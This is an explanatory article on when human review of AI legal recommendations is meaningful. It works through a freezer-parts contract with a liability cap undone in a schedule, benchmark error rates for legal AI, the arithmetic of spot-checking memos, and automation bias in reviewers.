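# Human review of AI legal recommendations: when lawyers and contract signers can challenge or accept them

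## What it means to review an AI legal recommendation

Human review of an AI legal recommendation means that a person checks the recommendation before anyone relies on it. A recommendation is an output that proposes a legal conclusion or action, such as "accept this clause". Sellers and regulators of legal AI both rely on this check. Anthropic advises on the product page for *Legal*, its contract-review software, that licensed attorneys should review all outputs. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, examined the New York court system's AI rules and guidelines and found that they treat careful human review as sufficient protection. He also found very little evidence on how often legal AI fails, or how easily a reviewer could detect the failures.

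A person can look at an output and approve it without being able to find a mistake in it. Review is meaningful when the reviewer could detect a wrong recommendation, is free to reject it, and has the time and motive to do so.

### What the tools produce

Legal AI tools run on language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They write by making one prediction after another, and are further trained to follow instructions. Prediction doesn't include checking a sentence against the law reports, so a model can produce fluent legal prose for which no authority exists. Invented content presented as fact, such as a case nobody ever decided, is called a hallucination. Williams cites a public database that lists over 2,293 incidents of hallucination.

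To reduce the problem, many legal products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first fetches documents (judgments, statutes, a firm's old contracts) and the model writes its answer from them. This gives the reader something to check the answer against. The system can still fetch the wrong passage or miss the right one, and the model can misstate what the documents say.

AI now handles a wide range of legal tasks. Anthropic's announcement *Claude per il settore legale* (2026) describes links from its Claude models to case-law databases, where a user can search for decisions and verify quotations. Other functions mark up contracts inside Microsoft Word, draft briefs and board papers, and turn a contract review into a plain-language summary for business colleagues. One connector checks a contract's cross-references and maps which provisions depend on which.

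Most lawyers who answer surveys now use AI. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) draws on more than 700 respondents. State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports a lower figure of 62%, up from 30% two years before. Research was the most common use, and ChatGPT, a general chatbot, was the most common tool. LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, a mid-2026 survey of 543 UK legal professionals by a company that sells legal AI, found that 94% had adopted the technology. The share concerned about inaccurate output had risen to 83%, from 57% at the start of 2024.

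### One contract, two reviewers

An adviser and a signer may both have to review the same recommendation. The adviser is a lawyer, in-house counsel or supervised member of staff who passes legal advice to someone else and is responsible for it. The signer is the person or company officer whose assent makes the contract binding. If the advice is bad, the adviser may face a complaint or a negligence claim, while the signer's company is still bound by the contract.

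Suppose a twenty-person company that makes control boards for commercial freezers is about to sign a contract to supply a much larger freezer manufacturer, which wrote the terms. Clause 14 caps the company's liability at whatever the customer paid it in the previous twelve months, about $300,000. Forty pages later, Schedule 3 exempts the cost of recalling freezers with defective boards from that cap. A bad batch of boards is the most likely problem, and a recall could cost millions. The company runs the contract through an AI tool, which recommends accepting clause 14.

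A tool can produce this result in ordinary use. A search for passages on limits of liability may return clause 14 but miss a schedule headed "Quality and returns". Or the model may have the whole text and compare clause 14 with the company's usual terms without connecting it to the schedule. Developers know about this risk. Anthropic's *Contract Review Skill*, a published set of instructions for reviewing contracts on behalf of in-house legal teams, requires the model to read the entire contract before flagging anything, because clauses interact, and to look for exceptions so broad that they eliminate a cap. A strong model with those instructions may well catch Schedule 3, and human review is meant for the cases where it doesn't.

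Suppose first that the company has a lawyer and her tool follows the format of this skill. The tool compares each clause with a playbook, the company's written list of standard positions and acceptable ranges, and grades it green, yellow or red. A yellow or red clause comes with an explanation and proposed new wording, while a green one gets only a note for awareness. So the lawyer sees the liability cap of twelve months' fees marked green, as in keeping with company policy. Because that grade is mistaken, she also misses the explanation and new wording, which are the parts most likely to make her stop and think.

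Without a lawyer, the director may see less. Anthropic's *Contract Review*, a version for small businesses with no in-house counsel, lists red flags, yellow flags and key terms, and explains in plain language who does what for how much. Anthropic instructs the model to skip any clause that is fair and standard in the market, and a cap at twelve months' fees looks like one, so the director could read the whole summary and find nothing about liability. Anthropic also tells the model to recommend seeing an attorney about red flags or binding decisions, and warns it that dangerous clauses often sit in schedules at the back. But a director with no red flags has little reason to pay for an attorney. Anthropic describes a similar sequence for a plug-in that connects users to LegalZoom, an online legal service. Users run the AI review and then book a lawyer for any flagged issues, so the unflagged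 Schedule 3 would not reach the lawyer.

The same defect leads these two people to make different mistakes. The lawyer who approves clause 14 because the tool graded it acceptable makes a commission error, because she follows a wrong recommendation. The director who never opens Schedule 3 because nothing drew attention to it makes an omission error. Automation bias, the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than the evidence warrants, makes both errors more likely.

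### Five conditions

Researchers have tried to list what a human overseer of AI needs. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the overseer must have the right information, detect the relevant cues in it, interpret them correctly, and be able to intervene in a way that is workable in the circumstances. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) quotes an older, more philosophical formula, under which an overseer is effective only with "causal power, epistemic access, self-control, and fitting intentions". For legal recommendations, these requirements amount to five conditions: access to the evidence, competence to judge it, time, freedom to refuse, and a motive to look. The review can fail if any one of them is missing.

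If the lawyer receives only the tool's report, the first thing missing is access to the full contract. The report quotes clause 14 accurately and its reasoning follows from the quotation, but the lawyer can't discover Schedule 3 by reading the report, however carefully. Quotations from the source do help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an assistant for court staff that backs each recommendation with quotations and tables from the case filings, so that a reviewer can verify it. In the freezer contract, though, a quotation shows only what clause 14 says. To find out whether something else overrides it, the lawyer has to read the rest of the contract.

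People without lawyers often look for a second opinion instead. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined a set of Reddit posts about AI legal advice and found that in about a tenth, the writer had asked several models the same question. In about a fifth, the writer had posted the AI's answer for others to check. A second opinion would help the director if he shared the full contract, but if he shared the summary, the second reader would miss whatever the first had missed.

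The reviewer also needs access to the document that someone will sign. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, describes a Florida appeal, *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, in which a lawyer told the court that he had found fabricated authorities in an AI draft and prepared a corrected version. The uncorrected draft still reached the court. Similarly, if the freezer company's lawyer strikes out the exception in Schedule 3 but the director then signs last week's attachment, the change has no effect.

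A director with the full contract and an afternoon to read it may see in Schedule 3 that "clause 14 shall not apply to Recall Costs" and still not grasp that this removes his company's protection against the one claim it is likely to face. Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025), in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, start from the idea that users must be able to notice that an AI system has made a consequential choice and must have enough context to judge it. The director lacks the legal context, while the lawyer understands the exception but may not know that bad batches are how this business loses money. Neither is fully competent to review the recommendation without consulting the other. Competence also includes some idea of where the tool tends to fail, and 34% of law-firm attorneys in Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) had received no AI training.

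Review also takes time, which is what the tools are bought to save. Anthropic's deployment guide, *Claude for the legal industry* (2026), reports that the company's own legal team cut the marking-up of contracts from hours to minutes per agreement, with a lawyer reviewing the work before it goes further. Minutes may be enough to check a proposed change, but not to find an exception the tool missed, because that means reading the contract, which is much of the work the tool was supposed to save. An output's verification cost is the time, skill and money needed to establish whether it is right. Where that cost is high, according to Williams, a lawyer can turn the task down, do it without the tool, use the tool only for parts she can check, or redo the work in full. She can also verify what she can and accept the rest at some risk of liability, but Williams does not include relying on the output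 with no review among the options.

Suppose she does find Schedule 3, but Sales has promised a signature by Friday and company procedure lets her hold up a contract only for red items. This one is green, so her approval adds little more than a name to the file. Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's technology and law committee, compares a lawyer in this position to a fuse, which cannot control the current and is there to absorb the failure. Having no choice may also make the reviewer less alert. In an experiment on overseeing a drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one.

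The director seems freer than his lawyer unless the customer refuses to change the contract. Even then, he can reject the recommendation by walking away, raising his price or insuring against a recall, and if he signs, he will know what he is signing. Review requires the freedom to disagree with the tool and act on that disagreement, but not the bargaining power to rewrite Schedule 3.

Reviewers also need a motive to check. A lawyer with the contract, the knowledge, the time and full authority may still not turn to the schedules if nobody would thank her for it. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs over critical engagement. An organisation can easily set such a target by accident. Anthropic, for example, suggests measuring a pilot's success partly by how often a lawyer keeps Claude's draft without a meaningful rewrite. Williams points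 out that a high rate of this kind may reflect either a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. The director has a stronger motive to check in one respect, since a recall could ruin his company, but he also wants the order, which gives him a reason to sign.

### Accepting a correct recommendation

If Schedule 3 instead dealt with pallet sizes, and nothing else in the contract affected the cap, the recommendation to accept clause 14 would be right. A lawyer who read the schedules, confirmed this and accepted the recommendation would have reviewed it as fully as if she had rejected it in the original case. A colleague who distrusted the tool and demanded a lower cap anyway would have done worse, because he would have spent the company's money on a pointless negotiation and perhaps put the order at risk.

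Researchers who study automation call the goal appropriate reliance, which means accepting the output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is measured as the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer accepts, and under-reliance as the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. Someone who approves everything has no under-reliance, and someone who rejects everything has no over-reliance, so a count of approvals or overrides reveals little until somebody works out which recommendations were right.

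A correct result can come from a bad review. A lawyer who approved the pallet-size contract without opening Schedule 3 reached the right answer, but she would have given the same answer about the recall.

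## The errors a reviewer must find and what it costs to find them

How long a review takes depends mostly on the kind of error the reviewer is looking for. A lawyer can find out in a minute or two that a cited case does not exist, but checking whether the tool overlooked an exception in the schedules can take as long as reviewing the contract without the tool.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI legal research, includes a sample question that illustrates the range. A Virginia haulage company chose two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer, and a finance company bought the trailers and leased them to the haulier for five years. The compressors failed four months after delivery. The manufacturer then went bankrupt, and its trustee refused to honour the warranty. The haulier has stopped paying the finance company and wants to know whether it is allowed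 to.

In Virginia this arrangement is a finance lease, in which the finance company supplies only the money. Once a business customer has accepted the goods, it owes the rent whether or not they work, and its claim for the defects is against the manufacturer.

### Five kinds of error

An AI tool's memo to the haulier's lawyer on this question might cite a Virginia decision that doesn't exist. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing citations like that, but an invented case is the easiest error to find. The lawyer can look up the citation in a case-law database or have software do it for her. No database holds every decision, so if the search finds nothing, she may have to try a second database before she strikes out the case.

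The memo can also misdescribe a real authority. A citation lookup would confirm that *C & J Vantage Leasing v Wolfe*, a 2011 Iowa decision on the same uniform rules, exists. But the memo could still present it as binding in Virginia, or quote a passage in which the judges were only setting out the losing side's argument. To catch these errors, the lawyer has to read enough of the judgment around the quotation to see what the court decided. She should also run the case through a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated it. These checks require legal training and take minutes, or an hour for a long judgment.

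Now suppose the memo correctly tells the haulier to keep paying but omits the rule that passes the manufacturer's warranty through the finance company to the haulier. Every statement in the memo is true, but the haulier pays its rent and never files a claim in the bankruptcy. The lawyer could look up every citation and read every case without noticing the omission, because those checks cover only what the memo says. To confirm that nothing is missing, she has to work out for herself which rules apply to the original question, which is the research the tool was supposed to do.

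The freezer company's lawyer has the same difficulty with "accept this clause", which implies that nothing else in the contract undoes the cap. She can run some quick, partial checks without reading the whole contract. A text search for "clause 14" would find Schedule 3 in seconds, because the exception mentions the clause by number. The search would fail if the schedule were worded "no limit of liability applies to Recall Costs". A checklist of the places where exceptions to a cap usually appear, such as indemnities, definitions and schedules, would catch more.

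Reviewers need a different kind of search to find errors where the law is right but the facts are wrong. A lease counts as a finance lease only if the customer received one of several kinds of notice about the supply contract. In the sample question, the finance company gave the haulier a complete copy of that contract before the haulier signed the lease. If the copy actually arrived a week later and the haulier had no other notice, the memo could state the law correctly and still reach the wrong answer. Legal research would not reveal this error, so the lawyer has to list the facts the rule depends on and check each one against the documents and the client's memory.

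Finally, the advice may be legally correct but useless to the client. A haulier that can't afford rent on two broken trailers may care less about its legal position than about handing them back for a reasonable settlement. The lawyer might learn this in one phone call to the client, but nothing in the memo will prompt her to make it. Drozdov and colleagues left negotiation, strategy and client counselling out of their test because such work has no single correct answer, so the error rates below don't cover this kind of mistake.

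### How often current systems fail

Drozdov and colleagues studied how often a lawyer could rely on an AI answer as written. Fifteen practising US attorneys wrote and reviewed 413 questions in eight areas of law, which took about four attorney-hours per question. For each question, they supplied a reference answer, the authorities it needed and an average of 9.4 yes-or-no criteria, all of which a correct answer had to meet. Thirteen AI models then researched the questions. They could search the web and a case-law database, read and store what they found, and take up to three hours per question.

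An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion and all the web addresses it cites are valid. The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of the questions correctly, and the weakest answered 12.6% correctly. With partial credit weighted by the importance of each criterion, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.4%. Its typical answer was mostly right, but more than half of its answers lacked something the attorneys considered necessary.

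Across all thirteen models, answers missed at least one criterion of the highest weight on 29.5% of questions. Another 4.3% of answers met every criterion and failed only because of a bad source. About 73% of all answers failed, so bad sources alone account for roughly one failure in seventeen. In the other failures, the model left out a required point or got it wrong, and a reviewer who only confirmed that the sources existed would have missed that.

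The trailer question produced several of these outcomes. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight authorities, all genuine, but missed one criterion. Kimi K2.6 met every criterion but cited nothing, so a lawyer would have had to find the authorities herself before relying on its answer. Five other models earned full marks.

The models passed 20.4% of the questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or overlapping legal regimes, and 29.9% of the others. Results also varied by field, from 44.2% in health law to 14.9% in family law. Access to sources mattered most. Claude Opus 4.8 fell to 8.7% when the researchers took away the tools and let each model answer once from memory.

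Newer models do better. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on 5 November, with 55.8%, in Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the running leaderboard for the same test. The leaderboard uses only the test's 208 private questions, but Claude Opus 4.8 scores 43.8% on those, so the gain comes from better models, not easier questions. In business and commercial law, the area closest to the freezer contract, the best score was 62.8%.

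The benchmark has no score for lawyers working without AI, so a pass rate of 43% or 56% does not show that the models do worse than people. The grading is also open to dispute. Another language model, GPT-5.4, marked the answers, after a trial in which it agreed with the majority of three attorneys on 87.4% of criteria. The attorneys agreed with one another 83.4% of the time. Experienced lawyers thus disagreed about one time in six on whether an answer met the criteria, even with a written list of them, which a lawyer reviewing a memo does not have.

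Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses 120 private tasks in 24 practice areas from Harvey, a company that sells legal AI. In one public example, the model must write a report on a company that is up for sale, searching its contracts for provisions that restrict their transfer or let the other party object to a change of owner. Three AI judges grade each document the model produces against a list of criteria. A task scores zero if the document contains a material hallucination, meaning an invention that would mislead a reader on a point of substance.

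The leading system in November 2026, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, met 94.4% of the individual criteria and produced about three material hallucinations per hundred tasks, but its all-pass score was only 20.8%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met slightly more of the criteria, 96.0%, but averaged 168 material hallucinations per hundred tasks and had an all-pass score of 8.9%. The two systems therefore need different reviews. Comparing the report with the contracts will often reveal something false in Muse Spark 1.3's work, but rarely in Astra for Law's. Most of the remaining errors in Astra for Law's reports are points that it left out or judged wrongly, which take a lot of work to detect.

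Invention is a larger risk when a model answers from memory. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, has a "hallucination rate" of 59% on a test of factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. So a model that got 70% of the questions right and had a rate of 59% would answer about 18% of all the questions wrongly.

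On the same test, two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had rates of 4% on some settings, so a developer can evidently get a model to answer "I don't know". The rates also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a drop from 92% to 51% between one OpenAI flagship model and the next, on an older set of questions.

None of these guessing rates is specific to law. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the original test, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and law is only one of its six domains. The rates are also a poor guide to how a model performs when it works from documents. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a guessing rate of 59%, produced only about six material hallucinations per hundred tasks in the Harvey test, where it had the source documents. A director who asks a chatbot about recall liability, without giving it the contract or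 letting it search, is more exposed to guessing than a lawyer who uploads the whole agreement.

The hallucination rate that writers on legal AI still quote most often is 17% to 33% of queries for commercial research tools. It comes from a Stanford study first released in 2024, before any of the models mentioned here.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an English solicitor is deciding whether to verify one statement in an AI memo. Let *p* be the chance that the statement is wrong, *d* the chance that the check would reveal the error, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of checking. The check prevents an expected loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so it is worth making when

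*p* · *d* · *L* > *c*.

Suppose the check catches 90% of errors, an error would cost £20,000, and the check takes £50 of the solicitor's time. If the statement has a 1% chance of being wrong, the check is worth 0.01 × 0.9 × £20,000 = £180, and she should make it. If the chance is 0.1%, the check is worth £18, and she should spend the time on something else. The check breaks even at an error rate of about 0.28%, or one statement in 360.

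The rule also helps a reviewer decide which checks to do first. Suppose the freezer company's lawyer thinks there is a 5% chance that some other provision defeats the cap in clause 14. She estimates that such a provision would lose the company $100,000 on average, after allowing for the chance that no recall happens. The text search for "clause 14" costs her perhaps $10. If it would catch 60% of such provisions, it is worth $3,000. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a problem falls to about 2.1%. Reading the whole contract might cost $1,200 and catch 80% of what the search missed, so it is now worth about $1,650. She should still read the contract, but the value of doing so exceeds the cost by much less than it did before the search.

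These inputs are estimates, and *p* is especially hard to know, though benchmarks give a rough idea of it. If the required elements of an answer failed independently, a model that passed 56% of questions with about nine elements each would get roughly 6% of the elements wrong, far above the break-even rate.

*L* depends on whose loss is counted. A solicitor on a fixed fee spends £50 of her own time on the check, while her client bears most of the £20,000 loss unless he complains or sues. So a check that is well worth making for the client may not be worth her time. The director of a company with no lawyer bears both the cost and the loss, but his *d* may be close to zero because he could read the right passage without understanding it.

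### A memo with forty claims

A solicitor usually relies on several statements at once. Suppose the memo makes 40 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or 66.9%, so about a third of such memos would contain at least one error.

If she checks a claim and finds no error, her confidence in it rises from 99% to about 99.9%. It doesn't reach 100% because the check misses one error in ten. If she checks ten claims and finds no errors, the whole memo has a 73.2% chance of being error-free (0.99899¹⁰ × 0.99³⁰). The table gives the results for other numbers of checks at £50 each.

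| Claims checked, no error found | Cost of checking | Chance that the memo is free of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 | 66.9% |
| 10 | £500 | 73.2% |
| 20 | £1,000 | 80.2% |
| 30 | £1,500 | 87.7% |
| 40 | £2,000 | 96.0% |

Finding no errors in ten claims raises the probability that the memo is error-free by only about six percentage points, because most of the doubt is about the 30 claims the reviewer did not open. Checking all 40 makes sense under the rule because it costs £2,000 and prevents an expected loss of £7,200, if each error would cost £20,000. The work is unrewarding, though, because even the full check would find no errors in about 70% of memos.

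A more accurate tool can reduce errors as much as a thorough review. If each claim had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, an unchecked memo would be free of errors 96.1% of the time, about the same as the fully checked memo in the table.

The assumption that errors are independent fails when they have a common cause, as many do. If the tool has applied the wrong state's law or relied on a repealed statute, a dozen claims may be wrong together. In the extreme case, 1% of memos would be entirely wrong and the other 99% entirely right. Each claim would still have a 1% chance of being wrong, but 99% of memos would be free of errors before any check, and a single check that found no error would raise that to 99.9%. Spot checks are good at finding errors that affect a whole memo but often miss an error in a single claim.

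The benchmark results suggest that real errors cluster somewhat. If Claude Opus 4.8 had met each of nine criteria independently about 85% of the time, it would have met all nine on about 23% of questions, but it passed 42.9%. Differences in the number of criteria per question explain part of the gap, but the model must also have missed several criteria on some questions and none on others.

Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. Drozdov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between models' failures, where 0 means the failures coincided no more often than they would by chance and 1 means that, on every question, the models either all passed or all failed. People who put their legal question to a second chatbot therefore get some new evidence, but less than they would from a reviewer whose mistakes were unrelated to the first chatbot's. A human checker's misses can be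 connected too. If she looks up every citation in a database that is missing a recent appeal decision overruling a case, she may wrongly clear every claim that depends on that case.

The calculation also ignores omissions. If the memo leaves out an exception, a reviewer won't find it by checking the 40 claims the memo does make. If one memo in ten omits something essential, the chance that a fully checked memo is both correct and complete drops from 96.0% to 86.4%.

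Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, studied a similar problem for libraries that publish AI-generated summaries. In their model, a document is either reliable, with no false claims, or unreliable, with a fixed number of them. A checker opens some of the claims at random and always recognises a false one. If the document has *n* claims, *f* of them false, and the checker opens *b*, the chance *q* that an unreliable document passes is the number of ways to pick *b* true claims divided by the number of ways to pick any *b* claims:

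*q* = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*).

With 40 claims, two of them false, and five checks, an unreliable document passes 76% of the time. To work out how far to trust a document that has passed, the checker also needs to know how likely it was to be reliable beforehand. If that chance was *g*, the chance after a pass is

*g* / (*g* + (1 − *g*)*q*).

If half of all documents are reliable to begin with, a document that passes the five checks still has only a 57% chance of being reliable. Bańka and Chudziak call this probability the predictive value of a pass.

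The same formula gives 72.9% for the solicitor's memo, with a starting chance of 66.9%, one false claim in an unreliable memo and ten checks. This is close to the 73.2% above. The calculations differ because the solicitor misses one error in ten and doesn't know how many errors a bad memo contains, but these differences nearly cancel out.

The paper's main result is that adding true claims to a document with a fixed number of false ones makes it more likely to pass review. Bańka and Chudziak assembled documents from claims that earlier researchers had labelled as supported or unsupported by evidence, and ran simulated checks on them. With two false claims and five checks, unreliable documents passed 22% of the time when they had 10 claims and 88% of the time when they had 80. The probability that a document that passed was reliable fell from 82% to 53%, which made a pass almost useless as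 evidence of reliability.

This matters for legal memos because AI models write long ones. The attorneys' reference answers in Legal Research Bench averaged 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers averaged about 2,320. Drozdov and colleagues found that much of the extra length in the models' answers was structure and exposition, such as background the question did not require and undisputed legal elements. These passages are usually correct, so a solicitor who uses her ten checks on them learns very little about the few sentences that determine the outcome of the case. Asking the tool for a shorter memo may improve the review more than an extra hour of checking.

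The formula also gives the number of checks needed to reach a chosen level of confidence. If a document is equally likely at the start to contain two false claims or none, reaching 80% confidence that it has none takes 5 clean checks in a document of 10 claims, 20 in one of 40 and 40 in one of 80. Reaching 90% takes 7, 27 and 53. The number of checks grows roughly in proportion to the document's length, so a firm that allows an hour of review for every memo will be less certain about the longer ones.

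The certainty a reader needs depends on the stakes. In the Bańka and Chudziak model, the reader should accept a document when the chance that it is reliable is at least *L* / (*V* + *L*), where *V* is the value of relying on a good one and *L* the loss from relying on a bad one. If a correct memo is worth £2,000 to the client and a wrong one costs £20,000, the threshold is 90.9%. The chance that the solicitor's memo is reliable is well below that after ten clean checks and first reaches it after 34.

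A good solicitor can improve on these figures because she doesn't check at random. In the trailer memo, she would start with the definition of a finance lease and the rule on rent, since the conclusion fails if either is wrong, and check the background last. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that real claims differ in importance, that errors can be correlated and that checkers make mistakes, but their model leaves out all three. Assuming a perfect checker makes review look more reliable than it is, though assuming random sampling also understates what a skilled reader can do with ten checks.

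### Whether checking cancels the savings

The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that the time lawyers save by writing with AI goes into checking its output, a problem he calls the verification-value paradox. AI produces legal text quickly, but some of it is false, and a lawyer can't tell which parts just by reading it. Her duties to the court and the client don't allow her to pass on false statements, so she must verify the text herself, and the more she uses AI, the more she has to verify. Yuvaraj concludes that the net value is often negligible and that lawyers should be cautious about using AI.

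Critics mainly object that Yuvaraj did not measure any of this. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a critique in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, points out that Yuvaraj's paper contains no studies of practitioners and no timings of lawyers at work. The paper gives no data to show that checking a case found by AI takes longer than checking one found another way. Lawyers who never go to court, including those who review contracts, get one paragraph in 28 pages.

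Slaw also argues that lawyers have always verified work such as junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and that checking and editing a decent first draft is faster than writing one. The comparison with junior colleagues is fair up to a point, since a partner who spot-checks a junior's memo also relies on a small sample. But she knows the junior's earlier work, so she has some idea of his error rate, and she can ask what he searched for and where he stopped. She has less information for judging a model that her firm installed last month.

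A commenter with more than thirty years in practice defended Yuvaraj below the article. He wrote that lawyers usually work from precedents and earlier documents, so a first draft from AI saves them less. He thought proving that a case does not exist could take quite a while. He also argued that the burden of verification depends as much on what AI omits as on what it includes.

His point about invented cases is the weakest of these, since a lawyer can quickly catch most of them with a database lookup. His point about omissions is much stronger, and it explains where the paradox holds. A lawyer might spend two hours looking for a decision that makes a business pay rent on broken equipment, but ten minutes reading one that an AI tool found. If the decision supports the point, she doesn't need to repeat the search. Many legal tasks have answers that are slow to find and quick to confirm. Other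 examples are locating a clause in 300 contracts and drafting new wording for a liability cap, which a lawyer can judge by reading it.

But if she needs to know that no Virginia court has decided the other way, she has nothing to read when the tool reports "none found". She can look at its list of searches, if it keeps one, and run a few of her own, but then she must either redo the research or accept the risk. The instruction to accept clause 14 poses the same problem. Yuvaraj is largely right about such tasks, and the Legal Research Bench and Harvey results suggest that in the best systems, missing points are now a larger problem than invented ones.

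Most assignments combine both kinds of task, so the net saving depends on the mixture and on how much of the second kind the lawyer would have done without AI. If she used to read every schedule and still does, the tool saves her time on drafting and looking things up. If she stops reading them, she will record a much larger saving, but part of it will be review she no longer does. The critique in Slaw called for measurements, and trials of legal work have since timed lawyers with and without AI. These trials can settle the dispute only if the researchers also count the errors left in the finished work.

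Lawyers can't easily tell from their own experience how often AI memos contain errors. Suppose a solicitor receives fifty memos with 40 claims each, and each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong. If she checks one claim per memo and her checks catch 90% of errors, she has a 64% chance of finding none, even though about a third of the memos contain at least one.

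## Why reviewers defer to the machine

A lawyer who has the contract, the skill and the time to find Schedule 3 may still approve clause 14 without looking for it. Automation bias explains much of this. Researchers have studied it since the 1990s, mostly in pilots, clinicians and members of the public rather than lawyers.

### How deference builds up

Without an AI tool, the freezer company's lawyer would ask what limits the company's liability and read through the contract to find the answer. When the tool puts a green mark next to clause 14, she instead asks whether the mark looks right, and she can answer that by reading only that clause.

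The reviewer's judgment also starts from the recommendation. People who begin with a suggested answer tend to adjust it too little when they meet other evidence, which psychologists call anchoring. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to assess job candidates for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI systems, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants showed little bias when they chose without suggestions, but when the AI was severely biased, their choices matched its picks about 90% of the time.

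Fluent writing makes an AI recommendation more believable. A trainee who did not understand a liability clause would probably write a hesitant note about it, and her supervisor would notice. A language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), a paper on AI writing suggestions, warns that a polished, authoritative presentation can make inaccurate suggestions seem credible. Access to AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know something. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), this happened even though the advice was almost always wrong and the researchers rewarded accuracy. A lawyer who doesn't admit that she is unsure has less reason to go back and check the contract's schedules.

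After a run of correct outputs, reviewers start to feel that checking is pointless. This is partly reasonable, because following good advice is usually rational, as *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* points out, and a tool that has been right a hundred times is probably good. But reviewers can also see a clean run because they check too little. The solicitor who checks one claim in each of fifty memos will probably find no errors, although about a third of the memos contain one.

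Anchoring and fluent prose mainly cause commission errors, because they make a wrong statement easier to believe. Omission errors come more from inattention. The director has stopped reading the parts of the contract that the tool didn't mention, so he misses Schedule 3 even though nothing on his screen misstates it.

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described both errors in research on aircraft cockpits. A pilot might shut down a healthy engine because a display wrongly reported a fire, or keep flying with a fault because no alarm had sounded. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence of automation bias in aviation, other monitoring work and medical diagnosis.

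### When a reviewer improves on the tool

A reviewer can make a tool's output better or worse, depending on how many errors she corrects and how many correct answers she spoils. Let *a* be the share of the tool's outputs that are correct, *r* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer keeps, and *w* the share of wrong outputs that she corrects. Then

Team accuracy = *a*·*r* + (1 − *a*)·*w*.

Under-reliance is 1 − *r*. Over-reliance is slightly less than 1 − *w* if the reviewer sometimes replaces a wrong output with a different wrong answer.

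Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time and the lawyer corrects 40% of its errors. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 900 are correct, and she fixes 40 of the 100 wrong ones. If she keeps 98% of the correct ones, she wrongly changes 18, and 922 final answers are correct, or 92.2%. If she keeps only 94%, she wrongly changes 54, and 88.6% are correct, which is less than the 90% she would get by accepting every recommendation.

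Review beats automatic acceptance when team accuracy is greater than *a*:

*a*·*r* + (1 − *a*)·*w* > *a*

(1 − *a*)·*w* > *a*·(1 − *r*).

The left side of the last line represents the errors she corrects, and the right side represents the correct outputs she makes wrong. With *a* = 0.90 and *w* = 0.40, she can make at most 4.4% of the correct outputs wrong, so *r* must exceed 95.6%. The limit becomes much stricter as tools improve.

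| Tool's accuracy | Share of correct outputs a reviewer can spoil before she does net harm, if she corrects 40% of errors |
|---|---|
| 56% | 31.4% |
| 75% | 13.3% |
| 90% | 4.4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

A lawyer who wrongly changes 5% of correct recommendations would improve the results of a tool that is right 75% of the time but worsen those of a tool that is right 90% of the time.

This calculation weights every error equally, but a client would not. A lawyer who fixes 40 errors and wrongly rejects 54 correct recommendations still reduces the client's losses if accepting a wrong recommendation costs, on average, more than 1.35 times as much as rejecting a correct one. The freezer company could have to pay for a recall if its lawyer accepts a wrong recommendation, but faces only an unnecessary negotiation if the lawyer rejects a correct one, so it should tolerate a fair number of needless queries.

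Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, provide data for trying out the formula, partly on legal questions. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed, questioned an OpenAI chatbot and then answered again. The researchers chose questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four, and told participants that the model was usually but not always right.

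Participants got 55% right on their own and 71% after consulting the chatbot, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting every answer it gave. Each participant faced one wrong answer, and 72 of the 192 corrected it, so *w* was 37.5%. The overall score implies that they kept about 82% of the correct answers, and they needed to keep more than 87.5% to beat the model. The 72 corrections also overstate how well participants caught errors on their own. In 20 cases, the chatbot supported the right answer during the conversation, so the participant only had to follow it. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in the chatbot's replies, worked out the answer from those replies, or did both.

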